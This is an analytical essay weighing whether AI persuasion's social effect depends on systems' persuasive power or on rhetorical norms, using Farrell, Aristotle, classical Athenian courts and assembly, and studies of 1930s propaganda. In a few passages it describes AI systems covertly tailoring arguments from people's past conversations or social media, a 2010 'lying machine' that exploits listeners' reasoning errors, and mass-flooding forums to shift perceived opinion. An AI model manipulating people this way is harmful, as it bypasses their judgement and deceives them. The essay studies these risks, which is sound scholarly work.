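# AI persuasion: the norms of rhetorical culture or the power of the persuader?

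## What the argument claims and how to test it

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, favour or do by giving them messages. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge bodies of text to write and converse fluently. People use them to argue for candidates and policies, to draft letters to officials and employers, and to settle disputes. In controlled trials, these systems now move opinions in conversation further than expert human persuaders do. Their effect on a whole society is a separate question with two competing answers. On the *power account*, the effect depends mainly on how persuasive the systems are. On the *norms account*, it depends mainly on shared expectations about who may speak in public argument, what counts as a reason, what a letter or speech shows about its author, and who checks it.

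The two accounts can lead to different predictions because an AI's success at persuading individuals doesn't determine its effect on society. A chatbot could win over nearly everyone who discusses a tax proposal with it and still leave the tax law unchanged, if few people in the country would discuss politics with a machine and legislators give no weight to opinions formed that way. A program that writes unpersuasive letters to a town council could affect local politics without changing any councillor's mind. Once councillors learn that anybody can send five hundred of these letters in an afternoon, they might stop reading residents' letters, and residents would lose a way of reaching their government.

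A system that persuades each listener less can still shift public opinion more. Suppose one system moves each listener by 10 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, but only 1% of adults hear it out. Average opinion among all adults then shifts by 0.1 points. If another system moves each listener by only 1 point but half of all adults hear it out, the average shifts by 0.5 points, five times as much. The second system's larger audience might be due to norms, but it might also be due to money.

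### The terms

The norms account has no standard statement. Its parts come from rhetorical theory and the philosophy of social norms, mostly from work written before chatbots could argue, and its terms need to be defined before the parts can be combined.

Both accounts need *persuasion* to mean changing what someone believes, favours or does by giving them messages, without force. Kampka and Kobylska (2025), surveying Polish scholarship in *Normy w komunikowaniu retorycznym*, report that scholars who had experienced communist propaganda often equated persuasion with manipulation. Others held that a persuaded person knows someone is trying to convince them, while a manipulator hides the attempt. The definition used here covers both open and hidden attempts, whether or not they are honest. It also leaves out the speaker's intentions, which matters because some critics of language models hold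 that a model has no intention to communicate, so its output is not communication. Hinton (2025), in *Towards an Ethos of Machines*, objects that this comes close to settling the question by definition, and points out that someone who doesn't know they are talking to a machine has the same experience as someone talking to a person.

*Persuasive power* is how far a given speaker or system moves a listener, on average, compared with no persuasion. Researchers can estimate it by randomly assigning people to hear a message or not, then taking the difference between the two groups' average opinions. The result is specific to the listeners, the topics and the setting, which has its own rules.

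A *rhetorical norm* is a shared expectation about public argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms in general as a group's rules about what is appropriate, required or forbidden, which social sanctions keep in place. Kampka and Kobylska give the example of the haka, the Māori ceremonial dance, in New Zealand's parliament. People who disagree about whether it is a political statement or an interruption disagree about a rhetorical norm. Kampka and Kobylska also list chatbots among the changes that raise the question of new norms, but they leave that question open. A *rhetorical culture* consists of all the norms, forms of argument and places of debate through which a community argues and decides.

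### Farrell's account of rhetoric

The phrase "norms of rhetorical culture" comes from the rhetorical theorist Thomas Farrell's *Norms of Rhetorical Culture* (1993), which is not about AI. Farrell drew on Aristotle to answer the old charge that rhetoric is the opposite of reason, defending it as an art of practical reasoning. Practical reasoning concerns what to do when the answer can't be proved, such as whether a city should build a wall or go to war. A speaker on such a question has to reason with an audience towards a judgement, using what its members already think. Farrell called rhetoric "the primary—indeed the only—humane manner" in which a society that lives by argument can keep its institutions learning from their past (quoted in Doxtader's *Inventing the Potential of Rhetorical Culture*, 2009, a volume on Farrell's legacy). The argument about AI doesn't need a claim this strong,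 but it borrows two of Farrell's concepts, the enthymeme and the forum.

An *enthymeme* is a public argument that leaves out a premise, which the audience supplies. Braet, in *The Enthymeme in Aristotle's Rhetoric* (1999), discusses an example from Aristotle. To show that Dorieus won a contest whose prize was a crown, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic Games, because everyone in the audience knows that Olympic victors receive a crown and supplies that premise. Listeners who had never heard of the Games could not infer from the same sentence that the prize was a crown.

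Scholars disagree over whether the missing premise is part of Aristotle's definition of the enthymeme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Rhetoric* says it is not. Aristotle observes that enthymemes often have few premises because an untrained audience cannot follow a long chain of steps, but an argument that stated every premise would still be an enthymeme. Braet holds that the argument logically needs its premise whether or not anyone states it, but that an enthymeme, as an act of public speaking, always leaves out what the hearers know and can supply.

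Both sides of the dispute agree that a speaker who wants an audience to believe a conclusion must find premises the audience already holds, or will take on trust, and show that the conclusion follows from them. For AI persuasion, this agreement matters more than the dispute. Aristotle, in *Rhetoric*, says that arguments from premises "not generally admitted or believed" fail to win assent. The paper *Enthymemes* (2006) attributes the enthymeme's force to the audience completing the argument together with the speaker. If so, a message persuades partly because of what its audience already believed.

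The *forum* is the place where this happens, together with its rules for speaking. Farrell's later essay *Magnitude Beyond Measure* (1998) repeats the book's definition, a symbolic environment in which positions and messages are "advanced, shaped, and provisionally judged", and applies it to the Nuremberg trials of 1945 and 1946, in which the Allies tried leading Nazis. Beforehand, the victors had to decide what sort of proceeding it would be. Churchill had favoured shooting the accused without a trial. The Allies also had to decide whether the defendants could have counsel, put their own case, and cross-examine witnesses, a practice for which the Soviet Union had no tradition. Each concession meant that the prosecution had to prove guilt that seemed obvious. Robert Jackson, the future chief American prosecutor, had accepted this burden in advance: "Courts try cases, but cases also try courts."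 He argued that the Allies should not pretend to try a man if they would not free him when they failed to prove his guilt.

In Farrell's reading, the right of the accused to answer gave the tribunal much of its authority. A forum also needs speakers and an audience who take it seriously. Without them it becomes an empty show, which Farrell thought was happening to American party conventions. Farrell also insisted that people build forums, largely by persuading one another, which makes it hard to treat norms as a fixed background to persuasion.

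Farrell's account has a weakness that carries over to AI. Aune (2008), in *Modernity as a rhetorical problem*, complains that Farrell substituted culture for society and so neglected social causes and the design of institutions. Aune notes that a speaker in the United States needs enormous sums of money to reach the public through the media at all. Anyone who studies forums without considering who pays for them will attribute to norms effects that money produced. Hinton has a similar worry about machines, and coins the term "zero persona" for the makers, owners and operators whose choices shape a system's words. Audiences may not know who these people are, even when they have firm expectations about who should speak.

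### The argument in premises

With these parts in hand, the core of the norms account runs as follows:

1. A message persuades an audience only through something that audience accepts as a reason.
2. What people accept as a reason, and from whom, depends on standards that they share and enforce on one another.
3. People also use those standards to settle which messages they hear, answer and act on.
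4. Therefore the same system, with the same persuasive power, will have different effects on societies whose norms differ.

Whether the opening premise is true depends on what "reason" means. If a reason is a proposition the listener could cite, the premise is false. Aristotle himself listed the speaker's character and the hearer's emotions beside argument as means of persuasion, and people do follow speakers they trust or fear. But if a reason is whatever moves a listener, the premise is true by definition and no evidence could count against it. A defensible reading between these two is that a listener has to bring something to the message (a belief it can build on, trust in its source, a concern it can stir), and that communities differ in what their members bring. This claim is empirical, and it would be refuted by a message that worked equally well on every audience, whatever its members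 believed and whomever they trusted.

The premise about shared standards has better support than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example that nobody would ask for a salary in proportion to their education if they expected pay to follow seniority. In such a workplace, the argument "I have a doctorate" would never be made. The entry also reviews evidence that private opinion is often a poor guide to conduct. In a 1969 study, whether people discriminated depended mainly on what they believed society thought they should do, rather than on what they personally thought right. The findings in this field are mixed, and none of those studies involved a machine. Still, they suggest that persuading people may not change what they do, because their behavior also depends on their expectations about others.

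Even if every premise is granted, the argument shows only that norms make a difference, while the norms account claims that they make the main difference. The premises imply that, for some pairs of norms, a system with the same persuasive power would affect a society differently. A defender of the norms account needs to show that this difference is usually larger than the difference between the effects of the weaker and stronger persuaders the society might realistically face under the same norms. Showing this requires examining cases, because reflection on the nature of argument can't establish which difference is larger.

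### The power account

The rival argument is simpler, and it deserves to be put as well as its defenders could put it:

1. Votes, purchases, verdicts and laws come out of the choices of individuals, and those choices follow, for the most part, from what individuals believe and favour.
2. Under any norms that let people hear a speaker at all, a more persuasive speaker changes more beliefs, or changes them further.
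3. AI systems out-persuade skilled humans in conversation, and one system can hold a vast number of conversations at once.
4. Therefore the effect of AI persuasion on a society will grow mainly with the persuasive power of the systems.

Here too the word "mainly" goes beyond the premises. A defender has to add either that differences in norms are small compared with the growth in power, or that they give way to it. Both additions have some support, as the enthymeme helps to show. If persuasion works through what an audience already accepts, then the best persuader is whoever knows most about what each audience accepts. Aristotle defined rhetoric as the ability to see what is persuasive in any given case. Hinton expects that language models could use earlier conversations, or a person's social media accounts, to tailor their words to that person without the person's knowledge. On this view,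 a strong persuader uses local standards to persuade rather than being held back by them.

A persuader may also change the norms themselves, since norms consist of expectations, which are beliefs, and a persuader changes beliefs. Norms sometimes change fast. For example, smoking in public without asking permission went from ordinary to unacceptable within a few years.

The first of two replies dates back to the *Rhetoric*, where Aristotle compared the skilled speaker to a physician, who can master medicine completely and still not heal every patient. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Aristotle explains, some audiences are too partisan or too corrupt for any speaker to persuade.

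The other reply is that norms depend partly on what people believe others think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms describes a survey in which every landlord said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. People can keep upholding a norm that most of them privately reject, because each is mistaken about the rest. A chatbot that privately persuaded a million people, one at a time, could therefore leave a norm in place, because each person would suppose that nobody else had been persuaded. A system that flooded a public forum with messages could also change a norm without changing anyone's own opinion, by shifting people's estimates of what others think.

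### Two senses of "norm"

The word "norm" can mean what people in fact expect of one another, or what they ought to expect. An observer can find out what the norms are in the first sense. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given the most widely used account of these factual norms. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* summarises her view as saying that norms are rules people prefer to follow if they have certain expectations about others. They expect others to follow the rule, and they believe others think it ought to be followed. Bicchieri calls this second belief a "normative expectation", which can be confusing because it is still a fact about what people believe and doesn't settle whether the rule is a good one.

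An ideal norm is a standard for judging a community's practice. Perhaps officials should weigh the arguments in a letter and ignore how many copies arrive, even in a country where no official has ever done so. Farrell's work moves between the two senses of "norm", and this is central to Aune's criticism that he had no coherent account of the gap between the aspirations of classical rhetoric and public life in actual democracies. Theorists of argument face the same difficulty. *The Social Epistemology of Argument*, a chapter written in 1985, defends the idea that an argument's strength can depend on what its audience understands and believes. Its introduction acknowledges the lasting worry that this leads to relativism, so that bad reasons would count as good ones for any audience that accepts them.

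The norms account is a causal claim, so it needs the factual sense of "norms", since an ideal that nobody holds has no effects. So norms can matter most without protecting us. Where people expect one another to believe the leader and to punish doubters, that shared norm will make even a mediocre speaker persuasive. Someone who wants to know whether a rhetorical culture is healthy also needs the ideal sense, but should not confuse the two.

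### Three questions for any case

An explanation of AI persuasion based on norms can be tested only if we identify the norms independently of the outcome. We can identify them from written rules, from what people say they expect of each other, or from what happens to those who break the rules. If a commentator instead infers the norms from the result, no result can count against the explanation, because they can say that weak norms let an AI campaign sway an election or, if the campaign failed, that strong norms stopped it.

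Behaviour alone does not show whether a people has a norm. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that the Ik, a starving people of hunters and gatherers, hunted alone and avoided receiving gifts. They were evading a norm of sharing, since a hunter with company would have had to divide the catch, but an observer who looked only at their conduct would have concluded that they had no such norm. Persuasive power cannot be inferred from behaviour alone either. If defenders of the power account infer a system's power from the size of its effect on society, then power explains the effect by definition. They have to measure power separately, against people who received no persuasion.

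Given independent evidence of both, three questions put the accounts to the test in a particular case:

1. Would a stronger persuader under the same norms have changed the outcome?
2. Would the same persuader under other norms have changed it?
3. Did the episode change the norms?

Researchers can test whether a stronger persuader would change the outcome by comparing speakers of different skill in one setting. They can test whether other norms would change it by comparing the same kind of message in two settings with different rules, or in one setting before and after a rule changed. If only the speaker's skill makes a difference, the result supports the power account, and if only the norms do, it supports the norms account. If both make a difference, the larger one shows which account explains more. If neither does, the explanation is probably something that neither account mentions, such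 as money, law or settled party loyalty.

Showing whether the norms themselves changed requires evidence of what people expected before and afterwards. A change can support either side, depending on how it came about. If a system argued people out of a norm, its persuasive power caused the change. Persuasive power had little to do with it if people dropped the norm because the system's mere existence made it pointless, as with the councillors who stopped reading letters.

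The test can be tried on the Nuremberg trial, with the authority of the verdicts as the outcome. Farrell credits so much of that authority to the court's rules that more eloquent prosecutors under the same rules would probably have added little. On his reading, the verdicts would have lost much of their authority if the same prosecutors had faced defendants without counsel. Farrell also suggests that the defendants strengthened the norms. Wilhelm Keitel, the former head of the German armed forces' high command, addressed his confession of guilt to the "High Tribunal", and by confessing to the court he treated it as entitled to judge him. These answers favour the norms account, but they rest on one critic's interpretation of one trial, and Farrell wrote that he knew of no scale for measuring the trial's success.

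## Orators, juries and speaking rules in classical Athens

Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC is the oldest well-documented case of a society arguing about skilled persuasion for hire. Teachers called sophists charged for lessons in public speaking, and speechwriters sold speeches to people with court cases. The citizens who listened decided wars, laws and verdicts by majority vote. They also made rules about speaking, and sometimes broke them. Because these rules differed between courts and changed over time, Athens, unlike the Nuremberg trial, allows a comparison of the same kind of speaker, and sometimes the same writer, under different norms.

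### Persuasion as a drug and as cookery

Gorgias, a Sicilian sophist, made the boldest claim for the speaker's power. *Gorgias' Encomium of Helen* (in a 1972 translation) is a display speech defending Helen of Troy, whom the poets blamed for leaving home with a Trojan prince. Gorgias considers four explanations for her leaving: the gods willed it, someone took her by force, someone talked her into it, or she fell in love. He argues that she deserves no blame in any of these cases. He calls speech "a powerful lord" that can stop fear and create joy, and says it acts on the soul as drugs act on the body. He concludes that the persuader does wrong and that the person persuaded is a victim, like someone who has been assaulted.

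Gorgias argues that speech has this power because people cannot remember the whole past, understand the present or foresee the future. They rely instead on opinion, which he calls "slippery and insecure". He then concedes that persuasion has the form of necessity without its power. This damages his defence of Helen, because if she could have resisted, she bears some of the blame. Gorgias ends by calling the speech a diversion for himself, so he may have written it more to advertise his skill than to set out a theory.

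In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias* (1925 translation), the character Gorgias boasts that an orator could beat a doctor in a contest before the Assembly for the post of city physician. Socrates gets him to admit that this works only on a crowd that knows no medicine. The orator doesn't need to know about health, only how to seem to know more than the doctor. Socrates refuses to call this an art. He says rhetoric is to justice as cookery is to medicine, because it aims at what is pleasant rather than what is best, and its practitioners cannot explain why it works.

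Both texts attribute the power to the speaker but make it depend on the listener's ignorance. *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024) applies Plato's charge to machines. It defines a sophist as a persuader who offers an argument while knowing that it may be invalid or rest on false premises. It describes a program from 2010, the "lying machine", which keeps its own beliefs separate from its model of what its audience believes and what reasoning mistakes that audience is likely to make. Even this program works only on listeners who make the predicted mistakes. Plato's charge may be unfair to the historical sophists. The classicist Michael Gagarin holds that persuasion was only one goal of their speeches, and not the most important.

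### Aristotle's complaint and Sarra's distinction

Aristotle began his *Rhetoric* with the rules under which an orator speaks, which neither Gorgias's speech nor Socrates's attack on rhetoric considers. He complained that earlier handbooks taught speakers to arouse pity, anger and prejudice and left out argument. He wrote that moving a judge to anger or envy is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it. If every city had the rules for trials that well-governed cities have, he argued, the handbook writers would have nothing to say. His example was the Areopagus, an ancient Athenian council that tried cases of intentional killing and forbade talk about anything but the matter at issue.

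On this view, a court can make a whole branch of persuasive skill worthless by refusing to listen to it. Aristotle thought irrelevant talk was more dangerous in the courts than in policy debates. Citizens debating policy guard against it themselves because their own vital interests are at stake, while jurors are deciding other people's affairs and tend to listen for their own satisfaction and give in to the speakers.

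Aristotle does not quite keep to this strict opening in the rest of the *Rhetoric*, where he studies the emotions at length. He also claims that true and just things naturally tend to prevail, so when judges decide wrongly, the speakers on the better side must have argued badly. Like Gorgias, he blames speakers for a bad decision, but he blames the ones who lost.

Sarra (2026), in *Legal Persuasion in the Age of AI*, distinguishes persuasion from persuasiveness, which helps to separate these claims. *Persuasion* is the psychological effect of changing a listener's mind, by whatever means. *Persuasiveness* is a quality that an argument shows by standing up to objections in a setting where opponents can raise them. A persuasive argument in this sense may fail to persuade anyone, because the listener is prejudiced or doesn't care. But rejecting it in favor of a view that has not faced the same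 test is arbitrary, and open to criticism for that reason.

It is hard to decide when an argument has met an objection. If the audience decides, persuasiveness may become indistinguishable from persuasion, and anyone else would need some authority to decide. Sarra acknowledges that radical sceptics reject the distinction and see legal decisions only as meanings imposed by those with the power to do so. Even so, the distinction gives speaking rules a purpose. A rule that guarantees a reply allows arguments to be tested against objections, even though it doesn't make anyone more eloquent. Sarra thinks that advanced AI may now be capable of both persuasion and persuasiveness, and worries that if it is widely used, what counts as shared opinion would depend on which commonplaces recur most often in texts.

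### How the rules worked

Athens had no public prosecutors, professional judges or lawyers. *Making direct democracy work* (Lyttkens, Tridimas and Lindgren, 2018) describes how Athens selected juries. Each year the city chose 6,000 potential jurors by lot from willing male citizens over thirty. On the day of a trial, further lotteries picked jurors from those who had turned up and assigned them to courts, partly to prevent bribery. Litigants spoke for themselves, but this custom did not ensure that they composed their own arguments, because those who could afford it hired speechwriters and delivered the purchased speeches as their own.

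A water clock, a jar that drained through a spout, limited how long each side could talk. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a fourth-century account of the city's government from Aristotle's school, says that the time allowed in private suits grew with the sum in dispute, and that an attendant stopped the flow while the clerk read out laws or testimony. A rich litigant could therefore pay for a better speech, but not for more time than his opponent had. Experimenters have since placed the same limit on AI debaters. After the speeches the jurors voted by secret ballot, and the case ended within the day.

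In the Assembly, which decided policy, any male citizen over twenty could speak and vote. Citizens voted by show of hands, which officials judged by eye. Most politicians who advised the Assembly in the fourth century held no elected office, so citizens could not vote them out for giving bad advice. But any citizen could prosecute the proposer of a decree under the *graphē paranomōn*, or indictment for an unlawful proposal. At least 501 jurors heard the case. If they convicted, they annulled the decree and punished the proposer, sometimes with a fine large enough to leave him in debt for life. A man convicted three times lost his political rights. An accuser who won less than a fifth of the votes had to pay 1,000 drachmas, about 500 days' wages, and could not bring such a case again.

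According to Lyttkens and colleagues, this procedure rested on the principle that the people were never wrong, so a bad decision meant that someone had given them bad advice. This principle extends Gorgias's defence of Helen to an entire city. It also gave politicians a reason to have others put forward their proposals.

The procedure may not have policed advice well. Historians know of 35 cases between 403 and 322 BC, and the historian Mogens Hansen thinks juries may have heard about one a month. Eighteen of the 35 concerned grants of citizenship or honours such as golden crowns, and only four concerned war or foreign policy. Lyttkens and colleagues suggest that these trials showed politicians how much support they and their rivals had. If so, a rule for punishing bad advice often served as a test of political strength, though the surviving speeches may exaggerate this because later copyists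 favoured clashes between personalities. There is better evidence that the rule constrained people. *Isonomia*, a study of the origins of legal equality, notes that both oligarchic coups that interrupted the democracy promptly abolished the rule.

### The same writers in two kinds of court

Lanni (2000), in *The Homicide Courts and the Dikasteria*, tested the Areopagus's reputation against surviving speeches. The Areopagus and the other homicide courts had a rule against irrelevant statements, but the popular courts (*dikasteria*) apparently did not. The *Constitution of the Athenians* mentions an oath to keep to the point in private suits, but no surviving speech from a private suit refers to it.

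In the popular courts, litigants freely listed their services to the city and attacked their opponents' characters. Lanni found only three such passages in the six surviving speeches for the homicide courts, and in two of them the speaker stops himself. One briefly attacks his opponent's record as a soldier, then remarks that it would be unlawful to say more. The scarcity is more striking because five of the six speeches are for the defence, and in private suits generally, half of defendants cited the public services they had paid for, compared with 23% of prosecutors.

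Antiphon and Lysias each wrote some of these speeches, for both homicide courts and popular ones. In a speech for the prosecutor in a killing case before a popular court, Lysias spent six sections on the bad character of the defendant and his family, including a brother executed for stealing clothes. The same writers' speeches differed between the two kinds of court. Supporting the norms account requires this kind of evidence, which is rare from the ancient world.

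The comparison has limits. The courts differed in their judges as well as their rules. The Areopagus consisted of perhaps 145 to 175 former magistrates who served for life, with a median age in the fifties, so speakers may have been adapting to older and more experienced listeners. The rule was also not fully effective, since litigants still begged for pity in the homicide courts. Finally, the comparison concerns what speakers said, not what they achieved, which is the subject of the power account. The nearest thing to evidence about results is a remark by the orator Aeschines, quoted by Lanni, that he had seen good speakers with witnesses lose before the Areopagus and very bad speakers without witnesses win. Aeschines was addressing a popular jury at the time, and part of his explanation was that the Areopagus made its own investigations.

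Historians disagree about what the popular courts were for. Josiah Ober, in a 1989 book that Lanni cites, saw them as a forum where elite litigants had to account for themselves to mass juries. Edward Harris argues that jurors felt bound by the letter of the law. Lanni's *Law and Justice in the Courts of Classical Athens* treats arguments from outside the law as vital to winning a case in the popular courts. Brewminate's *Social Norms in the Courts of Ancient Athens*, a republished essay, contends that the courts used these arguments to enforce informal norms, such as how a man should treat his friends and family.

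The Athenians clearly knew of the stricter model. One litigant in a popular court blamed the jurors for letting speakers wander from the point and told them to follow the example of the Areopagus. Lanni concludes that the city chose not to copy the homicide courts because it valued wide participation and juries' freedom to temper the law with fairness, but that it remained uneasy about the choice.

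### Mytilene, Sicily and the trial of the generals

The rules look less impressive beside some of the Athenians' decisions. In 427 BC the Assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, an allied city that had revolted, and to sell everyone else into slavery. The next day many citizens regretted the vote, and officials reopened the question. According to the historian Thucydides, Cleon defended the decree and scolded the citizens for treating debates as entertainment, while Diodotus argued that mercy would serve Athens better. Diodotus narrowly won, and a ship carrying the new decision reached Mytilene just in time to prevent the massacre.

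Lyttkens and colleagues call this second chance pure luck, and there may have been no formal remedy. Carawan's *The Trial of the Arginousai Generals and the Dawn of «Judicial Review»* notes that no known case of the *graphē paranomōn* can be securely dated before 415. But the absence of a rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the same citizens reversed themselves under the same rules after a night's reflection and another debate. Thucydides has Diodotus blame the Athenian norm of punishing advisers when things went badly, but never those who had voted for the advice. If both suffered alike, he says, the voters would decide more carefully.

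In 415 the Assembly voted to send a fleet to Sicily. Nicias, one of the chosen commanders, asked it to reconsider. When that failed, he tried to frighten the citizens by describing how large a force they would need, and they voted him the larger force. By 413 Athens had lost all of it. The formal rules worked as intended, since both sides spoke and the Assembly debated the plan more than once. But Thucydides reports that those who disagreed kept quiet for fear of seeming disloyal. If he is right, an informal norm helped to cause the disaster by keeping citizens from hearing objections they could have used to test the plan. The persuader's power may also have contributed, since Alcibiades, a gifted speaker, had argued for the expedition. However, Thucydides describes citizens who were already eager to go.

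Lyttkens and colleagues doubt it was a coincidence that the *graphē paranomōn* came into use around the time of the Sicilian failure. But the timing fits poorly, because the earliest secure case dates from the year the fleet sailed, two years before it was destroyed.

In 406, at the trial of the generals, a citizen invoked the procedure and the Assembly shouted him down. The generals had beaten the Spartan fleet near the Arginusae islands but had failed to rescue the crews of their own wrecked ships, and blamed a storm. According to Xenophon's *Hellenica*, they spoke only briefly at the first hearing because they did not get the time the law prescribed, but they were close to persuading the Assembly when it grew too dark to count hands. Before the next meeting, Theramenes, a captain the generals had named as responsible for the rescue, arranged for men in mourning dress to pose as relatives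 of the dead. His supporters bribed a councillor, Callixeinus, who then proposed a single vote on all the generals, without further speeches. One man told the Assembly that he had survived by floating on a meal tub, and that the drowning had begged him to denounce the generals.

Euryptolemus, a kinsman of one of the accused, served Callixeinus with a summons for making an unlawful proposal. Most of the crowd cried out that it was monstrous to stop the people from doing whatever they wished. Another citizen moved that the objectors should face the same vote as the generals unless they withdrew the summons, and they withdrew it. The presiding officials at first refused to put an illegal question to the vote, but all except Socrates gave way in fear. Xenophon reports that Euryptolemus then asked for separate trials, with each day divided into one part for the accusers, one for the defence and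 one for the vote. The Assembly accepted his motion, but after an objection under oath it voted again and chose Callixeinus's. It condemned eight generals, and the city executed the six who were in Athens.

Skilled speaking nearly saved these men twice. Darkness, the second vote and threats undid its effect, and threats are a kind of force, not persuasion. Euryptolemus's case was persuasive in Sarra's sense, at least as Xenophon tells it, because nobody answered it. It still lost, which is a problem for Aristotle's view that a wrong decision must be the fault of those who argued for the right one. His contrast between courts and assemblies fits the case better, because the Assembly was deciding other people's lives, as a court does, without giving the accused a court's full hearing.

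The crowd appealed to a norm of its own, that the people may do as they like, and put it above the law. The law was also less definite than it later became. Carawan finds it hard to say which law the trial broke, since no general statute guaranteed each citizen a trial by jury. Carawan also argues that the courts' power to review decrees as such emerged only in the aftermath. Xenophon, who admired Socrates, is not a neutral witness. Some historians, relying on another ancient account, think the generals themselves began the recriminations.

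The Athenians soon repented and, once again blaming the persuaders rather than themselves, voted to bring complaints against those who had "deceived the people", Callixeinus among them. More lasting changes followed in 403, when the city separated permanent laws from decrees and moved lawmaking from the Assembly to special boards. It's hard to know how much the trial contributed to these reforms, because a lost war and an oligarchic regime came in between. *Precautionary Constitutionalism in Ancient Athens* (Vermeule and Lanni, 2013) interprets the city's institutions as safeguards against the worst political outcomes, and the reforms fit that description. Under the revised rules, the democracy lasted another eighty years, with professional orators more prominent than ever, until Macedon defeated it in war. That is evidence against the claim in *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* that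 sophistry helped to bring down Athenian democracy.

### Who was allowed to persuade

The political theorist Bryan Garsten has made the best-known modern case for accepting these risks. *Saving Persuasion* (2006) defends rhetoric against Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant, who in different ways wanted to replace citizens' conflicting judgements with a single authoritative standpoint. Drawing on Aristotle and Cicero, Garsten argues that a speaker who tries to persuade people has to start from their actual opinions and feelings, then leave the judgement to them. Manipulation bypasses that judgement, while pandering only repeats what the audience already thinks. Garsten sees the danger of demagogues as a reason to design institutions carefully, not to give up on persuasion. The popular courts, as Lanni describes them, look like an attempt at such design, since the Athenians could have restricted what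 jurors heard but mostly preferred to trust them.

Athens is a flawed model because it trusted the judgement of only a minority of its residents. Women, slaves and foreigners had no political rights, and few of the remaining residents spoke often. Hansen estimates that no more than about twenty politicians were active at any one time, and fewer than a hundred in total between 403 and 322 BC. The exclusions still support the norms account as a causal explanation, because an Athenian woman could not address the Assembly however eloquent she was.

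Some foreigners reached Athenian juries through speechwriting. Antiphon wrote a speech for a young man from Mytilene who was tried for murder in a popular court about a decade after the city's revolt. The man had to explain his father's conduct in the revolt as well as answer the charge. Lysias was a resident foreigner with no right to speak in the Assembly, but jurors heard his arguments when paying clients recited them.

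## Radio propaganda in Germany, the United States and Rwanda

An Athenian speaker reached only the people within earshot, and an opponent usually had a turn to reply. In the 1920s and 1930s, loudspeakers and radio let one speaker address millions who could not answer back. This revived Gorgias's claim that speech works on listeners like a drug. Researchers could now test it, first with surveys and election returns and later with experiments.

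### Early theories of propaganda

The belief that propaganda was immensely powerful grew out of the First World War, when governments on both sides used posters, films and newspapers to keep their populations fighting. In *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell ranked propaganda among the most powerful instruments of the modern world. A year later Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations industry, argued in *Propaganda* that a few unseen people shape everyone else's opinions and that democracy requires this.

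Bernays advised anyone who wanted to sell more bacon to ask who influences what people eat, and then to get doctors to say publicly that bacon is wholesome. He thought this would work better than simply repeating advertisements telling people to eat it. The method works only where people expect doctors to know about food and to advise them honestly, so the publicist depends on a norm about who deserves to be believed. But Bernays also thought a skilled publicist could exploit that norm at will, as the power account predicts.

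### Erie County and the two-step flow

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee from Austria, wanted to know whether campaigns could manipulate the public as Hitler's propaganda seemed to. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, trace modern research on campaigns to the survey he ran with Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet in Erie County, Ohio, in 1940. They interviewed a panel of about 600 voters repeatedly between May and November, as Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third term. Because they returned to the same people, they could see who changed sides and when.

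Only about 8% of the panel switched from one candidate to the other. For about half, the campaign reinforced a choice they had already made. Many of the undecided chose the party that people of their income, religion and neighbourhood usually supported.

Voters also talked about the election more than they listened to speeches about it. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues proposed that ideas travel from radio and print to attentive people, whom they called opinion leaders, and from them to their friends, relatives and workmates. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed this *two-step flow* in *Personal Influence* (1955). The Erie County researchers argued that a friend might succeed where a broadcast failed, because people trust their friends, don't suspect a motive behind casual talk, and can get answers to their objections.

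The last of these reasons limits what we can learn about AI from the study, because a chatbot can answer objections and radio could not. Whether people trust a chatbot is a separate question, which depends partly on what they think a machine is entitled to advise them about.

The 1940 election was also a poor place to look for large effects. Both parties had money, newspapers and airtime, so voters who heard both sides might have kept their original choice even if either side alone could have changed their minds. Selb and Munzert therefore call American presidential elections a "least likely case" and instead studied a German campaign in which one side had far more energy and newer techniques than its rivals.

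### Hitler's speeches

Bavaria banned Hitler from speaking in public in 1925, and many other German states did the same. In the six years after Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927, Hitler made 455 public appearances. Selb and Munzert estimate the total attendance at 4.5 million or more. The Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932, and many historians have inferred from this rise that the speeches worked.

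The inference is weak because the party did not choose venues at random. Hitler tended to speak in populous places, often where the party had a chance of winning seats, and from 1932 near airfields, because he was by then travelling by plane. A simple comparison of places he visited with places he didn't could not separate the effect of the speeches from the differences that led the party to choose those places.

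Selb and Munzert dealt with this in two stages. They first estimated how likely Hitler was to visit each county, given its electorate, its past Nazi vote, the closeness of the race, local party membership, the distance to an airfield, and visits by Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker. They then paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about as likely to receive a visit, and compared how the two changed between elections:

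effect = (change in the visited county) − (change in its pair)

Suppose the Nazi vote rose from 15% to 30% in a visited county and from 15% to 29% in the unvisited county paired with it. The estimated effect of the visit would be 1 percentage point, even though the party's vote had doubled in the visited county. Selb and Munzert counted a county as visited if its main town lay within 10 kilometres of a speech. They excluded counties up to 10 kilometres further out because residents might have travelled to hear the speech.

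Most of their estimates were within one percentage point of zero, as a share of eligible voters, and hardly any were statistically significant. For the period from 1930 to July 1932, when the Nazis made their greatest gains, the estimated effect on their vote was negative.

The presidential runoff of April 1932 was the exception. President Hindenburg limited the campaign to six days and did not take part in it, while Hitler flew around the country and spoke 21 times. Hitler lost, but IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise* reports that his rallies gained him one to two percentage points in the areas where he held them.

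This study comes close to testing whether a stronger persuader under the same norms would have changed the outcome. Voters in counties Hitler didn't visit still met other Nazi speakers and local campaigners, so the study estimates what the party's most famous orator added to their efforts. In most elections, Selb and Munzert detected no added effect. This doesn't show that norms explain the party's rise. Selb and Munzert point to mass unemployment, weak institutions and a lack of support for democracy among both elites and the public, and only the last of these is plausibly a matter of norms.

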